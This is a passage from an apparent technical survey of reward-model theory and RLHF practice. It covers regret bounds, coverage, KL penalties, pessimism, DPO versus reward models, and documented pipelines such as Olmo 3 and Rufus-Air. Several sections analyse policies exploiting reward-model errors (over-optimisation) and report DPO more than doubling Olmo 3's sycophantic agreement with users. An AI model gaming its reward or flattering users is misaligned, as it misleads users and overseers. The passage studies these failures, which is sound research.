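$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\pi^\star)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

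The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. The other two are the underestimate of the target policy and the overestimate of the chosen one, so

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\le\epsilon\big(\sqrt{C_{\pi^\star}}+\sqrt{C_{\hat\pi}}\big).$$

The first coefficient measures coverage of a single target policy. The second is harder to control because $\hat\pi$ depends on the reward model's errors and isn't known in advance. A guarantee therefore has to bound $C_\pi$ for every permitted policy. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, call this global coverage. If all policies are permitted, the global coefficient is one over the probability of the rarest response. A 200-token answer in which each token had probability 1/2 would make it at least $10^{60}$.

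No level of average accuracy guarantees low regret for every problem. Suppose a bad response has base probability 1 in 10,000 and true reward 0, while all others have true reward just below 1. The reward model scores the others correctly but gives the bad one a score of 1. Its root-mean-square error is 0.01, but a policy that maximizes its score without restriction always gives the bad response and loses almost 1 in true reward. If the bad response were rarer, the error would be smaller but the loss would be the same.

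However, regret is low if the reward model's error is small on every response. If no reward is off by more than 0.01, the decomposition above limits regret to 0.02. Wang, Liu and Jin use this fact in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* to run ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms on estimated rewards, asking a judge only where the remaining reward functions disagree.

Luo and colleagues also measure error over all possible responses, not only the compared ones. They bound the regret of always choosing the top-scoring response by a constant times $E^{1/3}$, where $E$ is the squared error summed over all responses and averaged over prompts. The bound improves to $E^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$ if the best response usually wins clearly, where $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 measures how rare close contests are. Ignoring constants, $E=0.001$ gives 0.1 without this condition and 0.003 with it at $\alpha=0.9$.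 The decomposition above gives $\sqrt{2E}$, or 0.045, without the condition, so the condition improves the rate only when $\alpha$ exceeds 1/2. The main difficulty is making $E$ small, since it includes errors on responses that judges never saw.

### What a KL penalty does and doesn't repair

Under KL regularisation, the policy's penalty is never larger than the score it can gain. If scores lie in a range of $R$, the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is therefore at most $\eta R$, where a large $\eta$ means a weak penalty. Song and colleagues use this bound to define a weaker form of coverage, called local coverage, which requires the density ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to be bounded only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

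Local coverage always holds with some finite constant, but Song and colleagues point out that the constant can grow exponentially. A policy within 1 nat of the reference policy can give a response 10% of the time even if the reference policy gives it once in 570,000 times. Overestimating that response's reward by 5 adds 0.007 to the root-mean-square error under the reference policy and 0.5 to the policy's average score.

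Whether a KL penalty helps depends on how the errors are distributed. If they have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's with standard deviation $s$, then a standard inequality gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi[e]\le s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)} .$$

The divergence of best-of-64 from its base distribution is at most $\log 64-63/64$, or 3.2 nats, so with $s=0.1$ the overestimate would be at most 0.25. In the example with fabricated evidence, the overestimate is twice that, because the error is zero on most responses and very large on a few.

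Replacing best-of-$N$ with a KL penalty changes little in that example. The true reward peaks at 0.62 near $\eta=11$ and falls to 0.35 at $\eta=100$. The penalty gives the developer another way to limit optimization, but it doesn't distinguish good responses from overestimated ones.

The expectation under the square root in the change-of-distribution inequality equals $1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, so penalising this divergence instead of the KL divergence limits the overestimate directly. The two divergences can rank policies differently by risk. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.2 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 31. The policy that gives the one-in-570,000 response 10% of the time has a KL divergence of only 1 nat but a chi-squared divergence of about 5,700. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*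 (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Huang and colleagues that adds chi-squared regularisation to direct preference optimisation to avoid over-optimisation.

### A greedy policy that never recovers

Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which more data does not help. Four responses have the features $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the true weights are $-1$ and $0.1$, so the fourth response is the best, with a reward of 0.1. Judges compare the first response with the second $n-1$ times and the second with the third once.

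That single comparison is the only information about the first weight. The second response is the worse of the two, but it wins with probability 27%. When it does, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as its limits allow, about 1.36. The greedy policy, which always picks the top-scoring response, then chooses the first response and loses 1.0. With 10,000 comparisons, the root-mean-square error over the training pairs is only about 0.03 in this case, because only one of the 10,000 pairs is badly misjudged. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1.

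Their remedy is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest value that the data leave plausible. It has four steps:

1. Fit the weights $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood.
2. Form the confidence ellipsoid of all weights within a radius $f$ of $\hat\theta$, using the design norm from the bound for fixed lists.
3. For every policy, compute its lowest average reward over the ellipsoid, relative to a reference vector $v$.
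4. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

The third step has a closed form. If $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, the pessimistic value is

$$(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top\hat\theta-f\,\|\bar\phi_\pi-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}} .$$

The reference vector is necessary because labels determine only differences in reward. Without it, a policy could look uncertain just because the data can't determine the arbitrary constant in the reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. The next table uses the third response as the reference, a radius of 0.05, and the 10,000 comparisons from the unlucky case.

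| Response | True reward | Estimate | Uncertainty | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.9 | 1.46 | 100 | −3.54 |
| Second | −1.0 | 1.36 | 100 | −3.64 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 |

The pessimistic algorithm selects the fourth response, which no judge compared with any other. That response's density ratio is infinite, but its reward depends on only one weight, which the comparisons between the first two responses determine. With a radius of 0.2, the algorithm's caution would lead it to select the third response instead and lose 0.1.

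The proof uses the same three brackets as before, with the pessimistic value in place of the score. If the true weights lie in the ellipsoid, the pessimistic value never exceeds the true one, so the last bracket is at most zero. Only the target policy's bracket remains, which gives

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\le2f\,\|\bar\phi_{\pi^\star}-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}} .$$

The data therefore need to cover only the target policy. If the target's uncertainty is at most $\Lambda$, the loss shrinks in proportion to $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this worst-case rate by more than a constant factor. They simulated the four-response example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each sample size 100 times. The estimation error fell as expected with more comparisons, but only the pessimistic policy improved, not the greedy one.

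Pessimism protects against errors from too few labels, but not against a biased judge or a reward model that can't represent the truth, because the ellipsoid then shrinks around the wrong weights. In the example with fabricated evidence, about 300 of 10,000 random comparisons pair such a response with an ordinary one. If the reward model still overrates fabricated evidence after that many labels, the cause is probably not a shortage of data, and a penalty for uncertainty would be too small to help.

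### Pessimism for general reward functions

The closed form requires linear rewards. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to other classes of reward functions, including neural networks, and to rewards that depend on a whole sequence of actions. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood comes within a set margin of the maximum. It then returns the policy

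$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r}\Big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r]\Big),$$

where the minimum runs over the reward functions that remain and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is a known reference distribution. The subtraction has the same purpose as the vector $v$. Zhan and colleagues recommend using one of the two distributions that generated the training data.

FREEHAND can match any target policy that the data cover, with polynomially many samples. The coverage coefficient measures how large a reward function's error can be on comparisons between the target policy and the reference, relative to its root-mean-square error on the training comparisons. This coefficient is never larger than the one based on density ratios and can be far smaller, as with the fourth response above.

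For sequences of actions, the coverage requirement is stricter than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward at every step. Judges compare whole sequences, so the data may have to cover whole sequences too. If the target policy is twice as likely as the policy that generated the data to take the required action at each of 20 steps, the density ratio for the whole sequence is about a million. Zhan and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that coverage of whole sequences is sometimes necessary.

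The minimum over reward functions is hard to compute in general, so Zhan and colleagues propose replacing the constraint with a penalty term. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty used for InstructGPT as another approximation to pessimism, since it keeps the policy near responses the original model would write. The approximation is rough because a KL penalty treats all unusual responses alike, whereas FREEHAND penalises only those on which plausible reward functions disagree.

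### Reward modelling or direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) derives from the same regularised objective as reward modelling, but the two methods need different coverage. Suppose the reference policy gives responses $a$ and $b$ half the time each and never gives $c$. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of $a$ and $b$. A policy that gives $a$ 73% of the time and $b$ 27% therefore has the same loss as one that gives $a$ 0.73%, $b$ 0.27% and $c$ 99%. The second policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite, but the DPO loss does not penalise this.

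A pipeline with a separate reward model samples from the policy during training and can measure the divergence on those samples, so it would never choose $c$. Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is necessary for DPO to reach the best policy, while local coverage is enough for the pipeline with a reward model. Both methods can use the same fixed set of labels, so the difference comes from the new, unlabelled responses the policy generates during training.

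The same mechanism helps to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of both the winning and the losing response. The lost probability has to go to responses outside the data. According to Song and colleagues, this is desirable if the model generalises correctly from mediocre training responses to better ones, but otherwise DPO can make bad responses more likely. Their hybrid method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples. On a summarisation task, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO, as judged by GPT-4, and diverged less from the reference policy. It also did better on general chat benchmarks.

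Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods when the data cover every feature direction. Rewards are linear in $d_R$ features, and the logarithms of the policy's probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, up to normalisation. Leaving out the coverage and curvature factors, the loss in true reward is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}+\frac{K}{\eta}\quad\text{for reward modelling},\qquad\frac{\eta\,d_P}{n}+\frac{K}{\eta}\quad\text{for DPO},$$

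where $K$ is the KL divergence between the best unregularised policy and the reference. The term $K/\eta$ is the reward given up by staying near the reference policy.

With 50 features for each method, 450,000 comparisons and $K=5$, reward modelling can drop the penalty and lose about 0.01. DPO can't drop it, because its other term grows with $\eta$. Its loss is smallest, at about 0.05, when $\eta\approx212$. If the reward has fewer features than the policy, the difference between the two losses grows.

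At a fixed penalty, DPO's error term shrinks like $1/n$ and reward modelling's like $1/\sqrt n$. Nika and colleagues therefore conclude that DPO does better with very large samples if the penalty terms are similar. But the analysis of greedy sampling showed that, under a KL penalty, the loss in the regularised objective is quadratic in the reward error. The same argument gives reward modelling a term of order $\eta d_R/n$, so the $1/n$ rate is not specific to DPO.

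DPO has a clearer advantage if the reward features are inadequate. If the best linear reward function is off by up to 0.05 on some responses, the bound for reward modelling contains an extra 0.1 that no amount of data removes. DPO's extra term can shrink as the sample grows and the developer weakens the penalty, provided the policy class contains a good approximation to the best regularised policy.

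The next table summarises the coverage that each method needs.

| Method | Policies that the data must cover |
|---|---|
| Greedy policy on a fitted reward model | Every permitted policy |
| DPO (Song and colleagues) | Every permitted policy |
| Reward model with a KL penalty measured on fresh samples (Song and colleagues) | Policies near the reference |
| Pessimism (Zhu and colleagues; Zhan and colleagues) | The target policy |

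### Training for a range of distributions

Pessimism considers many reward functions that fit one dataset. Distributionally robust learning instead considers many data distributions near the one that produced the training set. Xu and colleagues apply it to DPO by minimising

$$\max_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim P}[\ell(z;\theta)],$$

where $P_0$ is the training distribution over prompts, response pairs and labels, $\ell$ is the DPO loss and $D$ is a measure of distance. The distributions within distance $\rho$ form a ball, and the robust loss is the worst average loss over that ball.

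With KL divergence as the distance, the ball contains the training distribution restricted to any type of comparison that makes up at least a fraction $e^{-\rho}$ of the data. At $\rho=2.3$, a policy with a low robust loss therefore fits every type that makes up at least a tenth of the data. No distribution in the ball gives probability to comparisons that were impossible under $P_0$, so the ball can't represent new kinds of prompts or responses. A ball based on Wasserstein distance can include new examples that resemble the old ones, because this distance measures how far probability has to move in the space of examples. Xu and colleagues cite concurrent work by Mandal and colleagues that uses total variation, which limits the share of probability that can change.

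The guarantee requires much more data than the ordinary one. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the robust parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Reducing the bound tenfold thus takes 10,000 times as many comparisons, rather than 100 times as many. The KL version also has a constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could improve the rate.

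Exact optimisation over the ball is impractical for a language model, so the Wasserstein and KL versions both use approximations. The Wasserstein version adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the input. The KL version weights each comparison in proportion to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, so badly fitted comparisons count more. At $\tau = 0.1$, the largest value in the reported benchmark results, a comparison with a loss of 1.31 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.31. Mislabelled comparisons usually have a high loss, so this version can amplify labelling mistakes.

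In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded fear in the text and then tested it on preferences that shifted towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the training preferences but deteriorated as the test preferences shifted, while both robust versions stayed stable. In another experiment, they trained Llama models on preferences from a public reward model and tested them on standard benchmarks.

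| Model and method | Instruction following (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Multi-step reasoning (MUSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion, Wasserstein version | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion, KL version | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 8 billion, KL version ($\tau=0.01$) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The KL version improved instruction following and mathematics considerably but lowered the larger model's reasoning score. The comparison omits the models' scores before preference training, so it doesn't show whether the robust method improved the models more or degraded them less. Each training pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten responses, and the higher-scoring one was labeled the winner. The theorem assumes independent responses and random Bradley-Terry labels, so it doesn't apply to this experiment.

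A single radius is also hard to interpret, since it combines changes in users, prompts and preferences. *TPO* (2026) gives each its own radius. It measures the distance between mixtures of user groups by total variation. If 70% of the training data come from one group and 30% from another, a radius of 0.1 covers every mixture from 60–40 to 80–20. A developer could set this radius from forecasts of who will use the system.

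None of these balls can include every distribution that an unrestricted adversary could choose. The theorem of Xu and colleagues requires every distribution in the ball to cover all feature directions, but an adversary could present the same pair every time, which covers only one. Even a moderate KL ball can violate this condition. If half of the comparisons provide no information about some feature, a ball of radius 0.69 includes the distribution made up of only those comparisons. The theorem also assumes that the training examples are independent draws from $P_0$. Its guarantee can hold if the distribution changes between training and later use, but not if someone chooses each training pair after seeing the earlier labels.

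## Which assumptions actual training pipelines meet

Which theorems apply to a reward model depends on where the responses came from, who labelled them, which pairs the developers kept and which policy they then trained. Few developers publish all of this. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Rufus-Air* that even open models tend to come with thin accounts of their post-training, and that the details another team would need are the scarcest. Apart from InstructGPT, the pipelines below come from open projects, and they don't show what closed laboratories do today.

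### Four documented pipelines

OpenAI's contractors ranked responses that came mostly from early versions of InstructGPT, so they were judging output from a model close to the one being trained. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* still describes sampling several responses from one model as the most common way to build pairs, but the three recent pipelines build them differently.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used only existing responses. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. In each round, the team trained a reward model on labels from language models, tested it on labels from people, and searched the pool for pairs similar to the test pairs, taking the most for those the model misjudged. If the model gave the human-preferred response a win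 probability $p$ of at most one half, the search returned eight similar pairs. Otherwise it returned $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is four pairs at $p=0.6$ and one at $p=0.95$.

This is active learning, and predictable choice could hold if each selected pair received a fresh label. However, the new labels come from a group of language models whose prompts include similar pairs that people have already labelled, so a new label depends on earlier labels as well as on the two responses. The second stage, which covers the remaining tens of millions of pairs, departs further from the theory. It keeps a pair without relabelling it whenever the current reward model agrees with the existing label, and language models decide the other cases. A second filter uses a reward model trained only on human-verified labels. Selecting pairs by agreement tends to exaggerate reward differences, as earlier examples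 showed.

An experimental version reverses the labels of pairs that the standard version discards. It averaged 88.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the standard version. Under the theory, one possible explanation is that when the curators' verdict replaces the old label wherever the two disagree, agreement no longer determines which pairs remain. But the experimental version also trained on more pairs, which could explain some or all of the difference.

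*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, describes the preference data for a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think. For each of 200,000 prompts, the winner is a response from Qwen3 32B and the loser is one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, so no judge is involved. The developers train on these pairs with DPO, then use reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. Rules or test cases check the responses to four fifths of these prompts, and Qwen3 32B scores the responses to the rest, which are general chat.

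Amazon researchers built Rufus-Air on the open base model GLM-4.5-Air and used an existing reward model from the Skywork series. In the last of eight training stages, this reward model scored the policy's own responses to 75,815 prompts. The team collected no new labels and did not refit the reward model.

| Pipeline | Independent candidate sets | Independent responses within a set | Labels not used for selection | One reward function behind the labels | Coverage of the final policy |
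|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | No, up to 200 prompts come from one user | Plausible | Likely, since every pair in a ranking counts | Doubtful, with about 40 contractors | Partial, as some responses come from already optimised models |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | No, earlier errors steer the search | Varies by source | No, agreement decides what stays | Doubtful, with people and several language models as judges | Not designed for one policy |
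| Olmo 3 Think (DPO stage) | Fixed list, with related prompts likely | Yes, one draw from each of two models | No judge, so the writer determines the winner | Yes, but it compares two writers | No, both writers are Qwen models |
| Rufus-Air | As for Skywork | As for Skywork | As for Skywork | As for Skywork | Unknown, with no labels on the policy's responses |

The entries marked "doubtful" reflect the number of different judges, not a measured failure of the Bradley-Terry model.

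### What two fixed writers teach

Olmo 3's pairs look least like ordinary preference data, yet they fit one theorem almost perfectly. One model writes every winner and another independently writes every loser, so the log-ratio formula of Pukdee and colleagues applies. A response's reward is $\log(p_{\text{strong}}/p_{\text{weak}})$, where the two probabilities are those of the larger and the smaller Qwen model writing it. If DPO fitted these data exactly, the trained policy would be

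$$\pi(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{strong}}(a\mid x)}{p_{\text{weak}}(a\mid x)}\right)^{\eta}.$$

Differences unrelated to quality also affect the policy. Suppose the two models differ only in how often they agree with a mistaken user, 40% of the time for the larger model and 25% for the smaller one. The odds of agreement are twice as high for the larger model. At $\eta=10$, an exact fit multiplies the policy's odds by $2^{10}$, so a policy that agreed 10% of the time would agree 99% of the time, far more than either Qwen model. Real training stops well short of an exact fit. *Olmo 3* reports training for one pass over the data and describes early stopping as important for good results.

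*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) provides evidence that something like this happens. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubles in the DPO stage and stays high through the reinforcement learning that follows. The paper studies a mixture of 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen models, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Training on the judged pairs alone led to less sycophancy than training on the unjudged pairs alone, which fits the formula if the larger Qwen model is the more agreeable one. But the judged pairs also come from a more varied pool of models, so the judge may not be the only cause.

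Filtering can also affect the learned reward. The developers remove chosen responses that mention other model developers, but don't filter the rejected responses. Because the filter depends only on the chosen response, chosen and rejected responses remain independent given the prompt, and the theorem still applies with the filtered distribution in the numerator. In the exact solution, a phrase that the filter removes from all chosen responses but that appears in some rejected ones gets an infinitely negative reward. The developers presumably want the model to avoid such phrases. A filter that removed chosen responses for being too long would penalise length in the same way.

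Further training Olmo 3 to imitate Qwen3 32B's responses made it worse, but training it on pairs that contrast the same kind of response with a much weaker one made it better. The coverage requirement that Song and colleagues prove for DPO doesn't rule out such gains, even though neither response in these pairs comes from the model in training, because the theorem concerns the worst case.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a second project, which reused the pairs for another model. At first, DPO lowered that model's accuracy. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, and its developers had left on two mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among those parts. With both switched off, DPO improved response quality and preserved reasoning. The same recipe had caused no drop in a conventional model, so the initial drop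 is poor evidence of a coverage problem.

### Judges that share errors with the writers

Language models now supply many labels that people once gave. A language model that judges responses may prefer those that resemble its own, and a reward model may inherit such a preference from the language model it is built on. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for this inherited preference. The team collected eight language models' responses to 977 prompts and had reward models built on different language models rank them. They compared ranks because scores from different reward models aren't comparable. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tülu (an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI) each ranked their own family's responses higher than the other reward models did. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the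 team separated the reward models by training data.

A judge's preference for responses from its own model family doesn't have to violate any assumption about noise. Suppose the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, but it adds a bonus $b$ to the reward of every response from its own family. The labels then follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward $r+b$ for those responses and $r$ for all others. Predictable choice can hold, the martingale proof applies, and maximum likelihood converges to a reward function that includes the bonus. If the judge picks its own family's response over an equally good one from another family 60% of the time, then $b \approx 0.41$, and collecting more labels only makes the estimate of $b$ more precise.

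The bonus cancels if every response in a candidate set comes from one policy and receives the same bonus, because only differences within a prompt affect training. It doesn't cancel in a pool of responses from many models, or if some of a policy's responses resemble the judge's style more than others do. Olmo 3 Think may be such a case. Qwen3 32B generates all the preferred responses in the DPO stage and then scores chat responses in the next stage, so it may reward traits that the policy has just learned from it. Rufus-Air has a similar but less direct overlap. Its reward model is built on Qwen3 8B, and several datasets in its first training stage contain text from Qwen models.

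The final evaluation of Rufus-Air partly guards against this. Chang and colleagues measured the effect of the reward-model stage on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The win rate against an older GPT-4 model rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on general prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. A preference peculiar to Qwen models is unlikely to have produced both gains, but a preference that most language models share, such as one for a certain tone, could still have produced them.

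Asking an AI judge repeatedly removes less noise than the number of answers suggests. If any two answers have errors with correlation $\rho$, then $m$ answers are worth

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At $\rho=0.5$, 16 answers are worth 1.9, and no number of answers is worth more than 2. The Skywork team combines repeated answers from each language model and then combines the results across models. The second step helps more if the models make different mistakes.

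Liu and colleagues measured how much each type of label contributed in the first round of their pipeline. Using language models alone to filter a random sample of existing pairs improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Giving these models similar human-labelled examples added another 0.9, and human filtering improved the score by 2.3 points over the starting model. Language models had produced many of the original labels, so the models doing the filtering may have repeated the mistakes they were supposed to find. They may also simply have been weak judges, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

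Human labels are not automatically fresh either, because annotators who consult a language model can pick up its errors. The protocol forbids them only from relying on one fully. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw just the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, while those who also had a guideline for each pair, a search engine and language-model assistants improved it by 3.2. The larger gain suggests that the help was worth the risk on these benchmarks.

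More comparisons don't always help, because extra labels average out independent noise but not errors that the labels share. In an early version of the same study's dataset, 12 million additional uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

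Agreement between reward models is weak evidence for the same reason. Of the 20 highest-scoring models on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, 16 were built directly or indirectly on the same model or trained on very similar data.

### From benchmark accuracy to training results

A benchmark measures how often a reward model picks the better response from candidates that someone else has assembled, so it estimates error on one comparison distribution. That estimate can mislead. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse policies after training. On the narrower task of best-of-$N$ selection in mathematics and programming, *RM-Bench* (2024), whose pairs differ subtly in content and style, reported larger gains from reward models with higher scores.

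Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to predict both uses. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, with responses from 20 language models. For most prompts, the reward model must find the one good response among four. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, but the new format accounts for part of the drop. The Skywork reward model used in Rufus-Air scores 93.7% on the original, where each prompt has one rejected response. If its errors on three rejected responses were independent, it would find the best of four 82% of the time ($0.937^3$). Its actual score is 78.4%. The drop therefore can't be used to measure how badly reward models handle unfamiliar responses.

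The team then tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 selection. Tülu 3 8B wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and each reward model chose one. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result on those benchmarks was 0.87. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain, so the correlation may be lower among good ones alone.

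In reinforcement learning, the relationship was much weaker. The experiments used 17 of the reward models to train Tülu 3 8B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and a KL penalty. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. When the reward model matched the training setup, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies about as good as the DPO version. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, so the scores could be used to identify those models but not to rank the rest.

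Two kinds of mismatch reduced performance substantially. One was training the reward model on comparisons for different prompts from those used in PPO, which is the kind of coverage failure the theorems describe. The other had a larger effect. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve the policy despite high benchmark scores, even though that model and Tülu 3 8B derive from the same base model. This also happened with a weaker KL penalty. Coverage theorems don't predict this result, because they take the class of reward functions as given and don't cover where the network's features come from.

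The difference between the two uses fits the theory, because best-of-16 caps the density ratio at 16, while PPO with a KL penalty has no fixed cap.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. The Rufus-Air team did the opposite, using a Qwen-based reward model with a GLM-based policy, and still improved its Arena-Hard results. The other benchmarks it monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. So a mismatch between the two base models doesn't always prevent gains, but without a run that used a GLM-based reward model, we can't tell whether a matching one would have done better.

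The choice of prompts mattered in that project. Chang and colleagues considered three public preference datasets and first scored the responses already in them. HelpSteer3 had the largest average gap between chosen and rejected responses, 6.65 points, compared with 4.18 for HH-RLHF. But when the policy wrote its own responses to HelpSteer3 prompts, reward rose only slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team concluded that the reward model couldn't score these responses reliably, and used HH-RLHF instead. The large gap between HelpSteer3's existing responses therefore didn't ensure that the reward model could score new responses to the same prompts.

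Those gaps also show how wide reward ranges are in practice, because the range must be at least as large as the average gap. A range of 6.65 makes the curvature constant 0.0013, so the bound for fixed lists requires about 6,600 times as much data as it does for a range of 2.

The team also found that the reward model couldn't judge whether responses met complex constraints, and left such prompts out of the final stage. A benchmark that scores each skill separately would have revealed this problem beforehand. On RewardBench 2, the same reward model picks the right response 94% of the time for safety but only 50% of the time for precise instructions, where random choice gives 25%. The prompts that the team kept concern helpfulness and harmlessness in short conversations.

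The other safeguard in Rufus-Air is the order of its training stages. Stages with rewards that are hard to exploit, such as tests for code, come first. The stage that uses the learned reward model comes last, so the policy has little time to exploit the reward model's errors. The released model comes from iteration 29 of this last stage. Stopping early limits how far the policy can move, much as a KL penalty does, but without a stated bound.

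*Olmo 3* reports that dropping the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, which it calls common practice, caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. Guarantees that rely on the penalty to keep density ratios finite don't cover such a run. Rules or test cases supplied the rewards for about 80% of the prompts, so the result gives little reason to drop the penalty when all rewards come from a learned model.

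Deliberately difficult responses reveal weaknesses that average accuracy hides. RM-Bench has three style conditions, from easy to hard. The reward model in Rufus-Air is right 92% of the time in the easy condition and 70% in the hard one. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters falls from 89% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The best standard model in the newer Skywork series falls only from 97% to 87%, so better data and a different starting model can prevent much of the drop.

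RewardBench 2 obtained some of the wrong answers to its factual questions by instructing language models to insert subtle errors, and took others from ordinary output. The ordinary mistakes were harder for reward models to detect. A developer who tests a reward model only on inserted errors may therefore overestimate how well it will handle the mistakes a policy makes by itself.
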